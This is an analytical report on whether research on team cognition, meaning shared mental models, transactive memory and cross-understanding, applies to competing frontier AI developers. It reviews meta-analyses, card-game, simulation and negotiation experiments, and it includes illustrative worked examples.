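# Whether findings on team cognition apply to rival AI developers

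## What research on teams found and what it takes for granted

Team cognition is how the members of a group organise and divide the knowledge they need to anticipate one another. Research on it began around 1990 with the observation that members of expert military teams could often coordinate without talking. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, credit this observation to the psychologists Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas, who hypothesised that the members had little need to ask questions because they already shared an understanding of the job. Researchers have since studied team cognition in cockpits, hospitals, nuclear power plants, SWAT units and sports teams, and they find fairly regularly that groups whose knowledge fits together do better work.

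Nearly all of the people in those studies were on the same side. Frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, are rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for customers and researchers, and each guards what it knows about its own models. They would still gain from coordinating on some things, such as warning each other of a dangerous flaw that all their models may have. This is a mixed-motive situation, in which the parties can gain by coordinating but also at each other's expense. Advice from team research, such as building a shared understanding early, may or may not work there. No study has tested it on rival AI developers, so the best starting point is what the team researchers measured and whom they studied.

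### Four meanings of sharing

A mental model is a person's picture of how something works, which they use to explain what is happening and predict what comes next. People share a mental model when they have similar pictures of how a task works, who does what and what will happen next. If everyone on a sales team has the same minimum figure in mind when they talk about success, that figure is part of their shared model. Lim and Klein (2006) report the usual reason for expecting shared models to help, which is that people with similar models can predict each other's responses when time is short and they have little chance to talk.

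Transactive memory is a division of knowledge in which each member of a group knows a part and everyone knows who knows what. In a design team, one person may know user interfaces and another hardware, and nobody needs to know both as long as everyone knows whom to ask. Team researchers adopted the idea in the 1990s to explain why groups that trained together outperformed groups whose members had trained separately.

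So "sharing" can mean having the same knowledge in several heads or having different knowledge in each. It helps to split the word further.

Similarity is the degree to which team members' mental models match each other. Accuracy is the degree to which they match a correct model, and researchers usually treat an expert's model as the correct one. Members' models can be perfectly similar and still inaccurate, as when five operators all believe that an open valve is shut.

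Team members' knowledge is complementary when they know different things that fit together. Transactive memory is the main case researchers have studied. Compatible mental models are closely related. They differ between members but lead them to act in ways that work together. For example, a surgeon and an anaesthetist see the same operation quite differently, yet each does the right thing for the other at the right time.

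Cross-understanding is how accurately each member of a group grasps what the others know, believe and prefer. Huber and Lewis (2010), in *Cross-understanding*, treat it as a property of the whole group, made up of each member's understanding of every other member's mental model. Two people with opposite views of a plan can still have high cross-understanding if each can state the other's view correctly. The evidence for its value again comes from teams. In *Being open matters*, a study of 156 people in 37 student teams, cross-understanding helped explain why teams that were open to different ways of thinking performed better. *Getting to Know You* extends the theory to gains for individual members, which a rival would be looking for, as well as gains for the team.

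These differences are mostly a technical matter in a team with one purpose, but between rivals they can decide the outcome. Two developers who both believe that whoever launches first will keep the market have highly similar mental models, and that similarity will make them race. Two developers who disagree about how dangerous a certain AI model is could still coordinate quite well if each knows which test result would make the other stop. A finding that similar mental models help teams is therefore not yet a reason to want them among competitors.

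### How researchers measure similarity

Much of the later work follows the method Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000) used in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*. They had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly a series of missions in a flight-combat simulation on a personal computer. Each student worked alone to fill in grids, rating how closely each concept was related to each of the others. The researchers measured models of the task (what the aircraft and the mission require) separately from models of the team (who does what, and how the two work together), then compared the two partners' ratings.

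The comparison used the quadratic assignment procedure, according to *Evaluating shared mental model measures*. The procedure calculates an ordinary correlation, which is 1 when two people's ratings rise and fall together, 0 when there is no pattern and −1 when one person's ratings rise exactly as the other's fall. Each concept appears in several pairs, so the ratings in a grid are not independent and the usual test of significance does not apply. The procedure instead shuffles the concept labels of one grid many times and counts how often a shuffled grid matches the partner's as well as the real one does.

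Mathieu and colleagues found that pairs with more similar mental models, of the task or of the team, went on to work together better and perform better. The quality of their teamwork fully accounted for the link between similar models and performance. Rival developers may come to see a problem alike but have no joint work for that similarity to improve.

An invented example shows how the method works and where it can mislead. Two developers, A and B, rate six pairs of concepts from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (very closely related). Three pairs are technical, and three concern a competitor's likely actions.

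| Pair of concepts | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training / skill at finding software flaws | 7 | 6 |
| Skill at finding software flaws / limits on who gets access | 5 | 5 |
| Computing power used in training / limits on who gets access | 2 | 1 |
| A rival's announced delay / a real slowdown | 6 | 2 |
| A real slowdown / a surprise launch | 3 | 3 |
| A rival's announced delay / a surprise launch | 1 | 7 |

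Both developers' ratings average 4. Subtracting 4 from each rating and multiplying A's remainder by B's for each pair gives six products, which add up to 1 (6 + 1 + 6 − 4 + 1 − 9). The most this sum could have been is 28, the sum of the squared remainders for either developer. Dividing 1 by 28 gives a correlation of about 0.04, so by this measure A and B share almost nothing.

Run the same calculation on the technical pairs alone, with their own averages, and it gives 0.98. On the three pairs about conduct it gives −0.90. A and B agree almost completely about the technology. They part ways over what an announced delay means: A takes it as a sign that the rival really is slowing down, B as cover for a surprise launch. Anyone who saw only the 0.04 would miss both the agreement they could build on and the exact point at which they would misread each other. (Three concepts are far too few for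 a real study. They allow only six orderings of the labels, so even a perfect match would come up by chance one time in six.)

The link between similar mental models and teamwork also depends on how researchers measure the models. In *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) pooled 23 studies. Where researchers had team members rate how pairs of ideas are related, similar models went with better teamwork, at a correlation of .27. Where they used agree-or-disagree questionnaires, the correlation was close to zero (−.05), though it varied a lot across the five studies. Similar models went with better performance under either method. Still, a joint declaration by several companies that they agree about the risks of AI looks more like the questionnaire than the pair ratings, because it records that they endorse the same sentences but not how each company connects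 the ideas in them.

### What the pooled studies found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. In their main review, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined 231 correlations from 65 studies of 3,738 groups, with some 18,240 people. Team cognition correlated with performance at .38. The correlation was higher when people rated the performance (.44) than when researchers counted something, such as targets destroyed (.31). Part of that gap may be a halo effect, since a supervisor who sees a team working smoothly may rate its output generously.

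They also asked whether cognition helps explain performance beyond two more familiar factors, how attached members are to the team and how well they work together. Those two factors explained 11.6 per cent of the variation in performance between teams. Adding cognition raised this to 18.4 per cent.

Seven years later, Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017), in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, repeated the analysis with the collection expanded to 128 studies. The overall correlation with performance was .35, and cognition now added 5 percentage points to the variation explained. In 2010, transactive memory had predicted performance better (.44) than shared and accurate mental models did (.32). With the new studies included, the order reversed, with mental models at .39 and transactive memory at .29. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that today's more specialised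 and scattered teams depend more on a common understanding of the problem. That could be right, but they offer this explanation after the fact, and a ranking that reverses when the database doubles is a poor guide to whether rivals should work on a common understanding or on a directory of who knows what.

In *Conditioning team cognition*, Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021) then asked when the link is strong and when it is weak. Using 107 studies with 7,778 teams, they again got .35 overall, with averages for different kinds of team ranging from .22 to .42. The three estimates agree well but are not independent, because both later databases grew out of the one from 2010 and two of the researchers worked on all three.

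A correlation of .35 between team cognition and performance means that the two measures share about 12 per cent of their variation (.35 squared). If both measures follow a bell curve, a team in the upper half for cognition has about a 61 per cent chance of being in the upper half for performance, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. That is a respectable effect by the standards of research on groups, but other factors account for most of the variation in performance. The researchers observed a correlation of .30, or 9 per cent of the variation, and raised it to .35 to allow for imprecise measurement.

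Niler and colleagues also estimate that the true correlation varies widely around this average, lying between .16 and .54 in about 80 per cent of settings. A correlation does not show which way the influence runs. Some studies measured cognition and performance at the same time, and teams that do well may develop better common models as a result. Other studies were experiments or followed teams over time, which gives some support to the idea that cognition comes first, but Niler and colleagues leave the question open.

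### What the findings take for granted

Behind all these numbers stand some conditions that team researchers rarely had reason to discuss, because their teams met them.

The plainest assumption is that members share a goal. For their review of measurement methods, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus included only studies of teams, which they define as groups whose members have a common goal and must cooperate to reach it. In their main review, they sorted studies by how much members depended on each other. No study fell into the "low" class, which was for groups in which people worked mostly alone and goals, feedback and rewards went mainly to individuals. Even individual goals are far from opposed ones, since two salespeople with separate targets may ignore each other in a way that two companies pursuing the same customer cannot.

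The measure of performance also depends on a shared goal. Niler and colleagues defined performance as how far a team attained its goal, typically measured by money earned or targets eliminated. Two rivals have no single score of this kind. They have a joint result, perhaps fewer accidents across the industry, and each has a private result, which may improve in ways that harm the other. Knowing more about the other side could help a rival improve its private result while worsening the joint one.

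Niler and colleagues list the methods that have built team cognition in past research: cross-training (in which members learn each other's jobs), group training, planning sessions, debriefs and briefings by a leader. Each method requires someone with the authority to make people take part. An airline can order its pilots to train together in a simulator, but nobody can order an engineer at one AI company to spend a month learning a job at a competitor, and the competitor would not let the engineer in. Some of the teams in these studies managed themselves, but they still worked within a larger arrangement that had set their task, such as a rescue operation or a university course.

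The research also assumes that information flows freely, or at least that members want it to. Transactive memory depends on this most, because people have to say truthfully what they know, believe what others say they know, and share their knowledge when asked. The standard questionnaire for transactive memory includes items on whether members find one another's knowledge credible. Teams do fall silent, and Lim and Klein give that as a reason why shared mental models should help. But they mean silence caused by urgency, as when a pilot in trouble has no time to explain, whereas a company that says nothing about an unreleased model has time to explain and has decided not to.

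The same applies to the measurement. The grid of ratings works because students in a flight simulator have no reason to lie about which concepts they think are related. A developer might have a reason, since an honest answer about how an announced delay relates to a surprise launch could be a trade secret.

### Whether cognition matters more where other supports are weak

Niler and colleagues reasoned that cognition should matter more to a team that lacks other supports, such as similar backgrounds or a clear leader. Members who have those supports can manage without a good picture of each other. Rival developers have no common leader, work in separate places and seldom meet, so by this reasoning cognition should matter more to them than to any team in the database.

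The results provide too little support for the argument. The table shows the comparisons Niler and colleagues made, with the number of correlations behind each figure in brackets. If the argument is correct, the middle column should have the higher number in every row.

| What they compared | Fewer supports | More supports |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, age, culture and the like | mixed: .42 (8) | alike: .32 (12) |
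| Reliance on people outside the team | high: .41 (17) | low: .32 (66) |
| Authority | no clear leader: .35 (74) | clear leader: .28 (13) |
| Expertise and training | mixed: .29 (19) | alike: .36 (7) |
| Time together | hours: .31 (30) | years: .30 (9) |
| Working hours | different: .22 (6) | same: .36 (70) |
| Place | dispersed: .27 (3) | together: .35 (62) |

Three rows match the predictions. Neither expertise nor time spent together made a reliable difference. The results in the last two rows are the opposite of what was expected. Cognition predicted performance less well in teams whose members worked at different times or in different places. (The abstract prints .36 and .35 beside the word "dispersion", but those figures belong to the teams that were not dispersed.) Rivals are about as dispersed as groups get, so on this evidence cognition should matter less to them. The evidence is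 thin, though, because the two rows together include only nine correlations for dispersed teams.

Niler and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Scattered teams may rely on shared documents and message logs, which would count as a support. Or teams that must work in one place, such as surgical or military crews, may do the kind of work that most needs common models. But if working apart counts as a missing support before the results are in and as a source of support afterwards, the idea of weak supports cannot be used to predict results for a new kind of group.

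The row on authority looks most relevant to rivals, but its result is fragile. Authority explained nothing further once Niler and colleagues allowed for the type of cognition each study had measured. Within types, they found a difference only for cognition measured by people's own impressions (.50 in teams without a clear leader, .35 in teams with one). Even that difference is hard to trust, because the main comparison uses 74 correlations from teams without a clear leader and 13 from teams with one, while the breakdown by type uses 30 and 59.

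The figure of .41 for teams that rely on outsiders comes from studies that measured cognition inside the team. They show that a product team with many outside stakeholders needs its own members to understand each other. They don't estimate the effect of understanding between the team and its stakeholders, so the figure doesn't show that common models matter most across organisational boundaries.

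Experiments on members with competing goals exist, but none of the seven comparisons in the table isolates goal conflict, so the analysis cannot show whether the correlation would rise, fall or change sign when members want different things. The closest comparison in DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's main review is between teams with mixed individual and collective goals and teams where collective goals came first. Shared and accurate mental models predicted performance at .38 in the mixed group and .28 in the other. The higher figure for mixed goals is mildly encouraging, but the same coding category also covered how much members needed each other to do the work, so the difference may have nothing to do with goals.

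Van Rensburg, Santos and de Jong (2023) examined goals more directly in *Sharing time and goals in dyads*. They surveyed 88 pairs, each a leader and a subordinate, and asked how far one person's success depended on the other's. Pairs who had worked together longer saw their mental models as more similar. The strength of this effect depended on how closely their goals were linked, which fits the researchers' expectation that people with linked goals reach a shared understanding sooner. This suggests that people without a common goal may still form common models, but later. The study is only modest evidence about rivals because, although the pairs came from many industries, the two people in each pair worked in the same team. It also measured how similar they thought their models were, rather than comparing the models with a grid of ratings, and the low end of its goal scale meant separate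 goals rather than opposed ones.

The argument from weak supports has a simpler problem. A high correlation between team cognition and performance in one kind of team means that teams of that kind with better cognition tend to perform better. It doesn't show how many of those teams develop good cognition. Team cognition could help rivals more than anyone else, but they might be unable to develop it because whatever deprives them of other supports also stops them from talking to each other.

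### The transfer question

Whether the findings apply to rivals is three separate questions, and a yes to one does not settle the others. In this report, "the transfer question" means all three.

It is unclear whether common models form among parties who want different things and hold information back. Team members train together, talk and watch each other work, while rivals see mostly what the other side chooses to publish. Rivals might still form similar pictures of the technology, since they work on the same problems, and poor pictures of each other, as A and B did.

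Even if rival developers form common models, those models may not improve joint results. In the flight simulator, understanding a partner better was useful only for helping them. A developer who can predict when a competitor will launch may use that knowledge to agree on a safety test before the date, or to launch a week earlier. A study of rivals therefore has to measure the joint result separately from what each side gains.

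The methods that build shared mental models in teams may not work when nobody can order the parties to take part. A debrief after an accident, for example, depends on participants being willing to say what went wrong. A rival developer's lawyers may advise its staff not to, so something else has to make it safe or worthwhile for them to speak.

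## Experiments on teams whose members have competing goals

Members of a team can also have competing goals. Two colleagues may want the same promotion, or one may want to finish a project quickly and the other to do it thoroughly. Researchers have created such conflicts in experiments, mostly with students, and these experiments are the closest that team research comes to studying rivals.

### Competitive rewards in a card game

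In *Helping Teams to Adapt*, Chen (2020) had students play a card game in teams of three, with a prize for either the best team or the best player. The game used 12 cards, the twos, threes and fours of each suit. The four of clubs lay on a target place, and the team had to replace it with the two of hearts. Each player held one card. One player could swap it only for a card of the same suit, another only for a card of the same colour, and the third only for a card of the same number.

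Suppose the number player holds the four of diamonds and the colour player holds the two of hearts. The number player swaps the four of diamonds for the four of clubs, since both are fours. The colour player then swaps the two of hearts for the four of diamonds, since both are red, which ends the round in two moves. Players could also draw from a face-down pile, ask a teammate for a swap (which the teammate could refuse), show their card to the others or skip a turn. The players sat in different rows and could not talk.

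Every team played two 20-minute tasks. In the speed task, they had to complete as many rounds as possible. In the economy task, they had to complete at least ten rounds in as few moves as possible. Some teams began with speed and others with economy, and Chen wanted them to adapt to the switch. A shared mental model that suits one task may be wrong for the next, in which case sharing it no longer helps. For example, three players who all like to draw from the pile will waste moves when they switch to the economy task.

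The experiment is therefore relevant to unfamiliar conditions, which AI developers often meet. Two companies may agree on how to recognise a dangerous model and then find that their newest models behave differently in tests. The agreement is then useful only if both companies revise it.

Chen measured the players' mental models by asking each player to write down routes to the target, once after a short practice and again after both tasks. Chen compared teammates' lists with each other to measure similarity, and with an expert's list to measure accuracy. Chen also measured updating, the change in a player's list between the two occasions, averaged over the team. The change was positive if the list became more like the expert's routes for the new task, and negative if it became less like them. Chen excluded three of the 70 teams because they failed the economy task, and five because of technical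 faults or missing answers.

| Average for the 62 remaining teams | Prize for best player | Prize for best team |
|---|---|---|
| Updating | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Similarity, speed task | .31 | .39 |
| Similarity, economy task | .34 | .31 |
| Accuracy, speed task | .26 | .34 |
| Accuracy, economy task | .26 | .31 |
| Rounds completed, speed task | 18.3 | 47.3 |
| Moves for ten rounds, economy task | 112.1 | 96.2 |
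| Adaptation score | .25 | .51 |

Teams playing for a common prize completed more than two and a half times as many rounds as teams whose members competed. Their lists also moved towards the right routes for the new task, while the lists of competing players on average did not. The difference in how far the lists moved is large, about 1.35 times the typical spread between teams (the standard deviation).

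However, competing players' pictures of the game were about as similar to each other as cooperating players' were. Once Chen controlled for the type of prize and the players' backgrounds, similarity did not predict performance in either task, and accuracy predicted it only in the speed task.

*Meeting the challenge of workplace change*, the journal version of the experiment, reports that updating mediated the effect of the prize on how well teams adapted, meaning that the prize affected adaptation through updating. In Chen's figures, the type of prize predicted the adaptation score with a coefficient of .63, which fell to .39 when Chen added updating to the calculation. Updating therefore accounts for a little over a third of the effect, and the rest came about in some other way.

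Even that third is uncertain, because players wrote their second list after they finished playing, and a team that plays well will discover good routes as it goes. Good play may have caused the updating as much as the updating caused good play. The adaptation score also adds together the shares of helpful moves in the two tasks, so a team that played badly from the start gets a low score for adapting.

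### Poor models or good models left unused

Competition could hurt a team by keeping its members from forming a correct model, or by giving them reasons not to act on one. In the speed task, Chen counted whoever made the last swap as the winner of the round. A number player who puts down the four of diamonds therefore lets the colour player win the round, so a number player who sees the route may still hold on to the card. Under the instructions for the economy task, the prize went to the player who used the fewest moves. Skipping a turn did not count as a move, so every player had a reason to wait for someone else to move.

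Chen's results suggest that competition did both kinds of damage. Updating predicted adaptation strongly in the cooperative teams (.63), but the link was weaker in the competitive teams (.29) and could have been due to chance. Taken at face value, this means that a better understanding of the task helped competing players less. But Chen did not test whether the two coefficients differ, and with about 31 teams in each group, they may not. In addition, the adaptation score for the speed task counts every refused swap against the team. Competing players have an obvious reason to refuse, whatever their mental models, so part of their low score probably reflects unwillingness to swap.

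It is also a little unclear how sharply the players were competing. In Chen's English description, the best player had to belong to the winning team, which gave teammates a common interest in winning. In the Chinese instructions that the students read, the prize for the speed task went to whichever player won the most rounds.

Other experiments show more clearly that people can hold back help when they know it is needed. Barnes, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2011), in *Mixing Individual Incentives and Group Incentives*, put 304 students into 76 teams of four, which defended an airspace in a computer simulation. One member of each team had half of the work, so the team could do well only if the other three helped. In about half of the teams, each member's $10 payment depended entirely on the team's result. In the others, half of the payment depended on the team's result and half on the member's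 own score.

Members with partly individual rewards worked faster and did more of their own work, but each made about half an error more. They also stepped in for a teammate 1.28 fewer times, compared with an average of 4.9 across all the students. Barnes and colleagues awarded the individual money by comparing each student with the person in the same seat on another team, so help fell even though teammates weren't competing with each other for it. AI developers compete with each other directly, so they have at least as much reason to put their own work first.

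Barnes and colleagues also review two earlier experiments. Quigley and colleagues studied 60 pairs of students and found that partners shared less information whenever any part of the reward was individual. Sharing less would make partners slower to form common models as well as to use them. Johnson and colleagues had teams play first for competitive rewards and then for a group reward. The teams kept behaving competitively after the switch, much like teams whose rewards had stayed competitive throughout. If the same holds for companies, an agreement that gives rivals a reason to cooperate may not change their behaviour straight away.

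Later studies also support the idea that competition makes people hold back. Dutcher (2024), in *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams*, found that competitive bonuses generally did worse than noncompetitive ones, because even a larger bonus did not bring out enough extra effort to make up for the lost help. CUHK Business School's *The Interplay of Competition and Cooperation in the Workplace* describes an experiment in which more than 100 participants from Tsinghua University played games of cooperation and trust in pairs before and after competing for rewards. They were less willing to cooperate afterwards. Neither study measured mental models, so they do not replicate Chen's finding on updating.

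### Learning each other's private goals

People with separate goals may help each other less. Pearsall and Venkataramani (2015), in *Overcoming Asymmetric Goals in Teams*, studied 280 business students in 56 teams of five. They found that making members feel more like one team does not solve this problem by itself.

The teams had worked together for most of a semester, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The “I” in “team”*. In the eleventh week, the students answered questions about how strongly they identified with their team and how much the team wanted to learn. A week later, half of the teams did a bonding exercise in which they heard a short lecture on commitment, held a paper aeroplane contest, chose a team name and made a banner. The next week, every team did a simulated climb of Mount Everest.

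Each climber's role had its own way of earning points. Robert H. Smith School of Business's *How to Get Your Team to Pull Together* (2015) gives two examples: the photographer earned points for staying an extra day or two at one of the camps, and the leader earned a point if everybody reached the top. Players knew each other's goals only if someone volunteered them. In each round they received information about the weather and their health, then voted on whether to keep climbing or stay put.

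Identification with the team made little difference by itself, and the wish to learn made only slightly more. Teams with a lot of both did significantly better. Pearsall and Venkataramani explain this by "team goal mental models", which are members' understanding of all the goals in play, including each member's private goals. After the climb, they tested how well the players could identify their teammates' goals. Teams with a lot of both qualities had a more accurate understanding and planned better, and this accounted for their better results.

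An accurate team goal mental model is much like cross-understanding applied to goals. If a team knows that the photographer earns points for an extra day in camp, it could take that day when bad weather would have kept everyone there anyway. Otherwise, the other members will see the photographer voting to stay for no apparent reason.

This is probably the most encouraging of the experiments for rivals, because people with conflicting goals did better by learning about those goals. But the wish to learn helped mainly in teams that also had a sense of belonging, and two AI companies have no obvious equivalent of the name and the banner. The researchers assigned the bonding exercise but only measured the wish to learn, so teams that scored high on it may have differed in other ways too.

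The scoring also helped because the researchers compared the teams' total points, which rose when a player gave up one personal point so that two teammates could each earn one. Rival companies have no common score of this kind.

### The wish to look competent

People may fail to learn about their teammates because they are busy making a good impression. *Getting to Know You* examines this in 859 students, who worked in 163 teams (160 in the abstract) running simulated companies for most of a semester. Before the teams began work, the students answered questions about three motives: to learn, to prove their ability to others, and to avoid looking incompetent. Six weeks into the work, each student rated how well they understood what every teammate knew, believed, cared about and preferred. The team's cross-understanding score was the average of these ratings.

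Cross-understanding correlated with team performance at .21, so the two share about 4 per cent of their variation. Students from teams with high cross-understanding also did better in a test they took alone about two weeks after the team competition ended, though this effect was even smaller. If a team was one standard deviation higher in cross-understanding, its members scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on the test.

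Teams that wanted to learn developed more cross-understanding and performed better as a result, but only where the other two motives, proving ability and avoiding looking incompetent, were weak. Companies in the simulation scored 605 on average. In teams with little wish to prove their ability, each additional point on the scale for wanting to learn was associated with a score about 28 points higher, through cross-understanding. Where that wish was strong, the difference was about 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The difference was 38 points where the wish to avoid looking incompetent was weak and 5 where it was strong.

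The researchers found that these motives act early, by weakening the link between wanting to learn and understanding one another. They did not test whether understanding, once a team has it, is less useful to people who want to impress each other. The result therefore fits with Chen's finding that competition kept players from correcting their models. The evidence on whether competition also makes a good model less useful still comes mostly from Chen's two coefficients and the studies of helping.

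However, the questionnaire measured personal inclinations rather than rivalry (one item was "I prefer to work on projects where I can prove my ability to others"), and teammates in this study gained together when their company did well. The students also rated their own understanding, and people can be confident but wrong about what a colleague wants. Pearsall and Venkataramani used a better measure by checking whether players could identify each other's goals.

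The rivals in this simulation were in different teams, which ran competing companies in the same industry. Each team's decisions changed the conditions for the others, so a student who understood how another company's managers thought might have gained a good deal. But the researchers measured cross-understanding only within each company, so the study lacks the comparison that would be most informative about AI developers.

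### Telling teammates about an outside goal

Sackett and Fitzsimons (2021), in *The Effects of Extra-Team Goal Disclosure on Team Performance, Viability, and Satisfaction*, tested what happens when one team member tells the others about their goals. They formed 65 teams of three to five people, each including a research assistant who posed as an ordinary participant. Each team proposed a mobile app to help first-year students, and four university executives scored the ideas out of 20.

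When the members introduced themselves, the assistant did so in one of five ways. In some teams she gave only her name. In others she added that she really wanted to do well on the task. In the rest she said the same sentence after mentioning one of three outside goals. These were learning something useful for a university task force, getting a summer job in the laboratory, and running for student government, which combined learning with a better CV.

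Teams that heard a teammate disclose an outside goal scored 0.81 points higher than teams whose teammate said nothing extra. Their members were also more satisfied (by 0.63) and more willing to keep working together (by 0.71), both on seven-point scales. Goals that involved learning reliably raised the score, but purely self-serving goals did not. Sackett and Fitzsimons conclude that disclosing a goal helps beyond any effect of the enthusiastic sentence that came with it.

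Their own figures do not support this. Enthusiasm alone raised the score by 1.54 points, nearly twice the 0.81 points for enthusiasm together with a goal. It raised satisfaction about as much as the combination did (0.62) and willingness to continue slightly less (0.57). Sackett and Fitzsimons treat the 0.81 as an addition to the 1.54. If it were, the teams that heard the sentence, with or without a goal, would have averaged about 2.15 points more than the silent teams. But a simpler calculation in the same paper puts the effect of the sentence at only 0.94. That number makes sense if it compares the teams that heard enthusiasm alone with all the other teams, in which case 1.54 and 0.81 are both measured from the silent teams. The figures for satisfaction and willingness to continue fit the same reading. The goal seems to have added nothing to the quality of the ideas.

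How disclosure worked is also puzzling. Teammates saw the assistant as more committed, and this was associated with higher satisfaction but lower performance. Perhaps they left more of the work to her, although Sackett and Fitzsimons warn that the result may be due to chance. Trust made no difference, which is not surprising in teams that worked together for seven minutes. With only 12 to 14 teams in each group, none of these differences is very reliable.

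The experiment shows that someone can admit to a personal motive without visible harm to the team. But Sackett and Fitzsimons deliberately chose motives that were all compatible with doing the task well. They left conflicting goals to later research, noting that people often keep quiet about goals that conflict with the team's. A developer that wants the results of a joint safety test in order to improve its own product is in a position rather like the assistant's. But the experiment doesn't show how partners would react if a developer said it wanted the results in order to delay a competitor's launch, since that motive is unlike the assistant's.

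### What the students still had in common

All of these students still had a team, a task and an experimenter. The experimenter provided much of the assurance that a common goal provides elsewhere. A player in Chen's card game might resent losing the prize to a teammate, but had no reason to doubt that the software had counted the moves correctly or that someone would pay out the 150 yuan. Rival AI developers have to agree on what to count and who should count it, and each may suspect the others of cheating.

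The students also could not rewrite the rules or start a rival expedition, though they could refuse a swap or vote to stay in camp. A company, by contrast, can leave a joint project when it gets ahead, and its partners know this from the start.

The experiments were also short, and little was at stake. The low stakes could make the results too optimistic about rivals, since people may guard information more carefully when billions of dollars depend on it. But the results could also be too pessimistic, because Chen's players had only 40 minutes together, while companies that will meet again for years have more reason to keep each other's goodwill and more time to learn how the others think.

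The researchers also judged success by the team's result in the card game, the climb and the brainstorming task. They did not report whether the members who best understood their teammates used that knowledge to win at those teammates' expense.

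## Experiments on negotiators who want different things

Unlike teammates, a buyer and a seller each want to gain at the other's expense, and each has information the other wants, but neither gets anything without a deal. Researchers reproduce this mixed-motive situation by assigning people roles in an imaginary sale and giving each person a private list of how many points each possible term is worth to them. These experiments can test whether shared mental models form, and whether they help, when the parties' interests conflict from the start.

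### Agreeing on the problem but not the solution

In most of the experiments, the two sides negotiate several issues at once and value them differently. Suppose developers A and B are negotiating a safety arrangement. They must settle how long new models will undergo shared testing before release, and how much they will tell each other about the flaws they find. A has a model almost ready to sell, so delay is expensive for it. B's next model is a year away, but B has few security staff and would learn a lot from A's reports.

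| Term | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|
| Testing: 2 weeks | 10 | 0 |
| Testing: 6 weeks | 5 | 1 |
| Testing: 10 weeks | 0 | 2 |
| Reports: summary | 2 | 0 |
| Reports: partial | 1 | 3 |
| Reports: full | 0 | 6 |

If they choose the middle option on both issues, A gets 6 points and B gets 4. But if B accepts two weeks of testing in return for full reports, A gets 10 and B gets 6, so the total for both sides, or joint gain, rises from 10 to 16. Negotiation researchers call it logrolling when each side gives way on the issue it cares about less.

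A and B can agree on all of this and still disagree about which deal to choose. B may hold out for six weeks of testing with full reports, which would give B 7 points and A 5. A will object that B gains one point while A loses five. B will answer that A's preferred deal gives A most of the benefit. Neither has misunderstood anything. They disagree on the solution because they want different things, even though they agree on the structure of the problem, meaning what the issues are, how much each side cares about them and which deals leave both worse off than necessary.

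An understanding of the negotiation's structure is probably the best candidate for what rivals can share, since neither has to give up its own aims. But B can learn how much delay hurts A only if A reveals it, and B can then use that information to pressure A.

Even if A and B understand each other correctly, they may not choose the better deal. If B cares mainly about keeping up with A, it may prefer the middle options, which leave it 2 points behind, to the trade, which leaves it 4 points behind. The points also cover only A's and B's interests. The deal with the highest joint gain has the least testing, which may be bad for the people who use their models.

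### Similar models and better deals

In *A Look into the Mind of the Negotiator* (2003), Van Boven and Thompson compared the mental models of negotiators who had reached the best available settlement with those of negotiators who had not. They studied these models as associative networks, or maps of the ideas a person connects with each other. Researchers commonly build such maps from ratings of pairs of concepts, as in the flight simulator research.

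The successful negotiators understood the payoffs better, as well as how to trade issues and exchange information. The two people in a successful pair also had more similar mental models than people in other pairs did.

The good deals may have made the negotiators' mental models similar, rather than the reverse, because two people who stumble on a good trade learn from it what each of them valued. Accuracy could also explain both results. If two negotiators each understand the same payoffs correctly, their models will be similar for that reason alone, and the same understanding could help them reach a good deal.

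Van Boven and Thompson also compared ways of training negotiators. Training through experience was more likely than instruction to give people mental models like those of the successful negotiators. After ten weeks of experience-based training, people had models similar to those of successful novices, but more abstract. This is encouraging for rivals, because a company could train its own negotiators to look for trades without first building a relationship with a competitor, although it still would not know what that competitor wanted.

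### When the two sides' models converge

In *The Dynamics of Consensus Building in Intracultural and Intercultural Negotiations*, Liu, Friedman and colleagues (2012) ran two studies that measured negotiators' mental models before and after a negotiation to see whether the models changed. In the first, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers negotiated the sale of a children's cartoon to a television station. Some pairs were American, some were Chinese, and some had one member from each country. On price, one side's gain was the other's loss, but the two sides could trade the timing of payments against the number of times the station could show each episode.

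Each person rated 55 pairs of concepts, such as "competition" and "relationship with the other party", a few days before the negotiation and again straight after it. The correlation between buyers' and sellers' ratings rose from .20 to .33, so people with opposed interests came to see the problem more alike, and most pairs negotiated for only about 45 minutes. But a correlation of .33 means that their ratings shared only 11 per cent of their variation. Every buyer and seller pair reached a deal, so a deal evidently doesn't require very similar mental models.

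The size of the change is also doubtful. Pairs from the same culture began at .32 and mixed pairs at .15. If these are ordinary averages, an overall figure of .20 would require about seven in ten pairs to be mixed, when only about one in five were. Weighting the two groups by their size gives a starting point of about .29, which would make the rise to .33 quite small. (The group sizes contain a slip too. They add up to 157 pairs, but the 294 participants make 147.)

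Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to know who changes their mind. They measured the need for closure, the wish to reach a firm judgement and be rid of ambiguity. People with a high need for closure changed their models less (a correlation of −.39), and their pairs ended up with less similar models and a smaller joint gain. These effects were stronger when the two people came from different cultures and so started with models that were further apart.

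Concern for face, the wish to be respected and protect one's reputation, had the opposite effects. People who cared more about it changed their mental models more (.22), and their pairs ended with more similar models and larger joint gains. These effects were also stronger in mixed pairs. Liu and colleagues stress that this motive is different from wanting to help the other side. The finding is more useful for rivals than one about kindness would be, because a negotiator can want an opponent's respect while still trying to get the better deal.

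This result seems to conflict with *Getting to Know You*, in which the wish to look competent hindered mutual understanding in student companies. Perhaps a negotiator who wants respect has to watch the other person closely, whereas a student who fears looking foolish avoids asking questions. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different questionnaires. Concern for reputation may not make a company more open.

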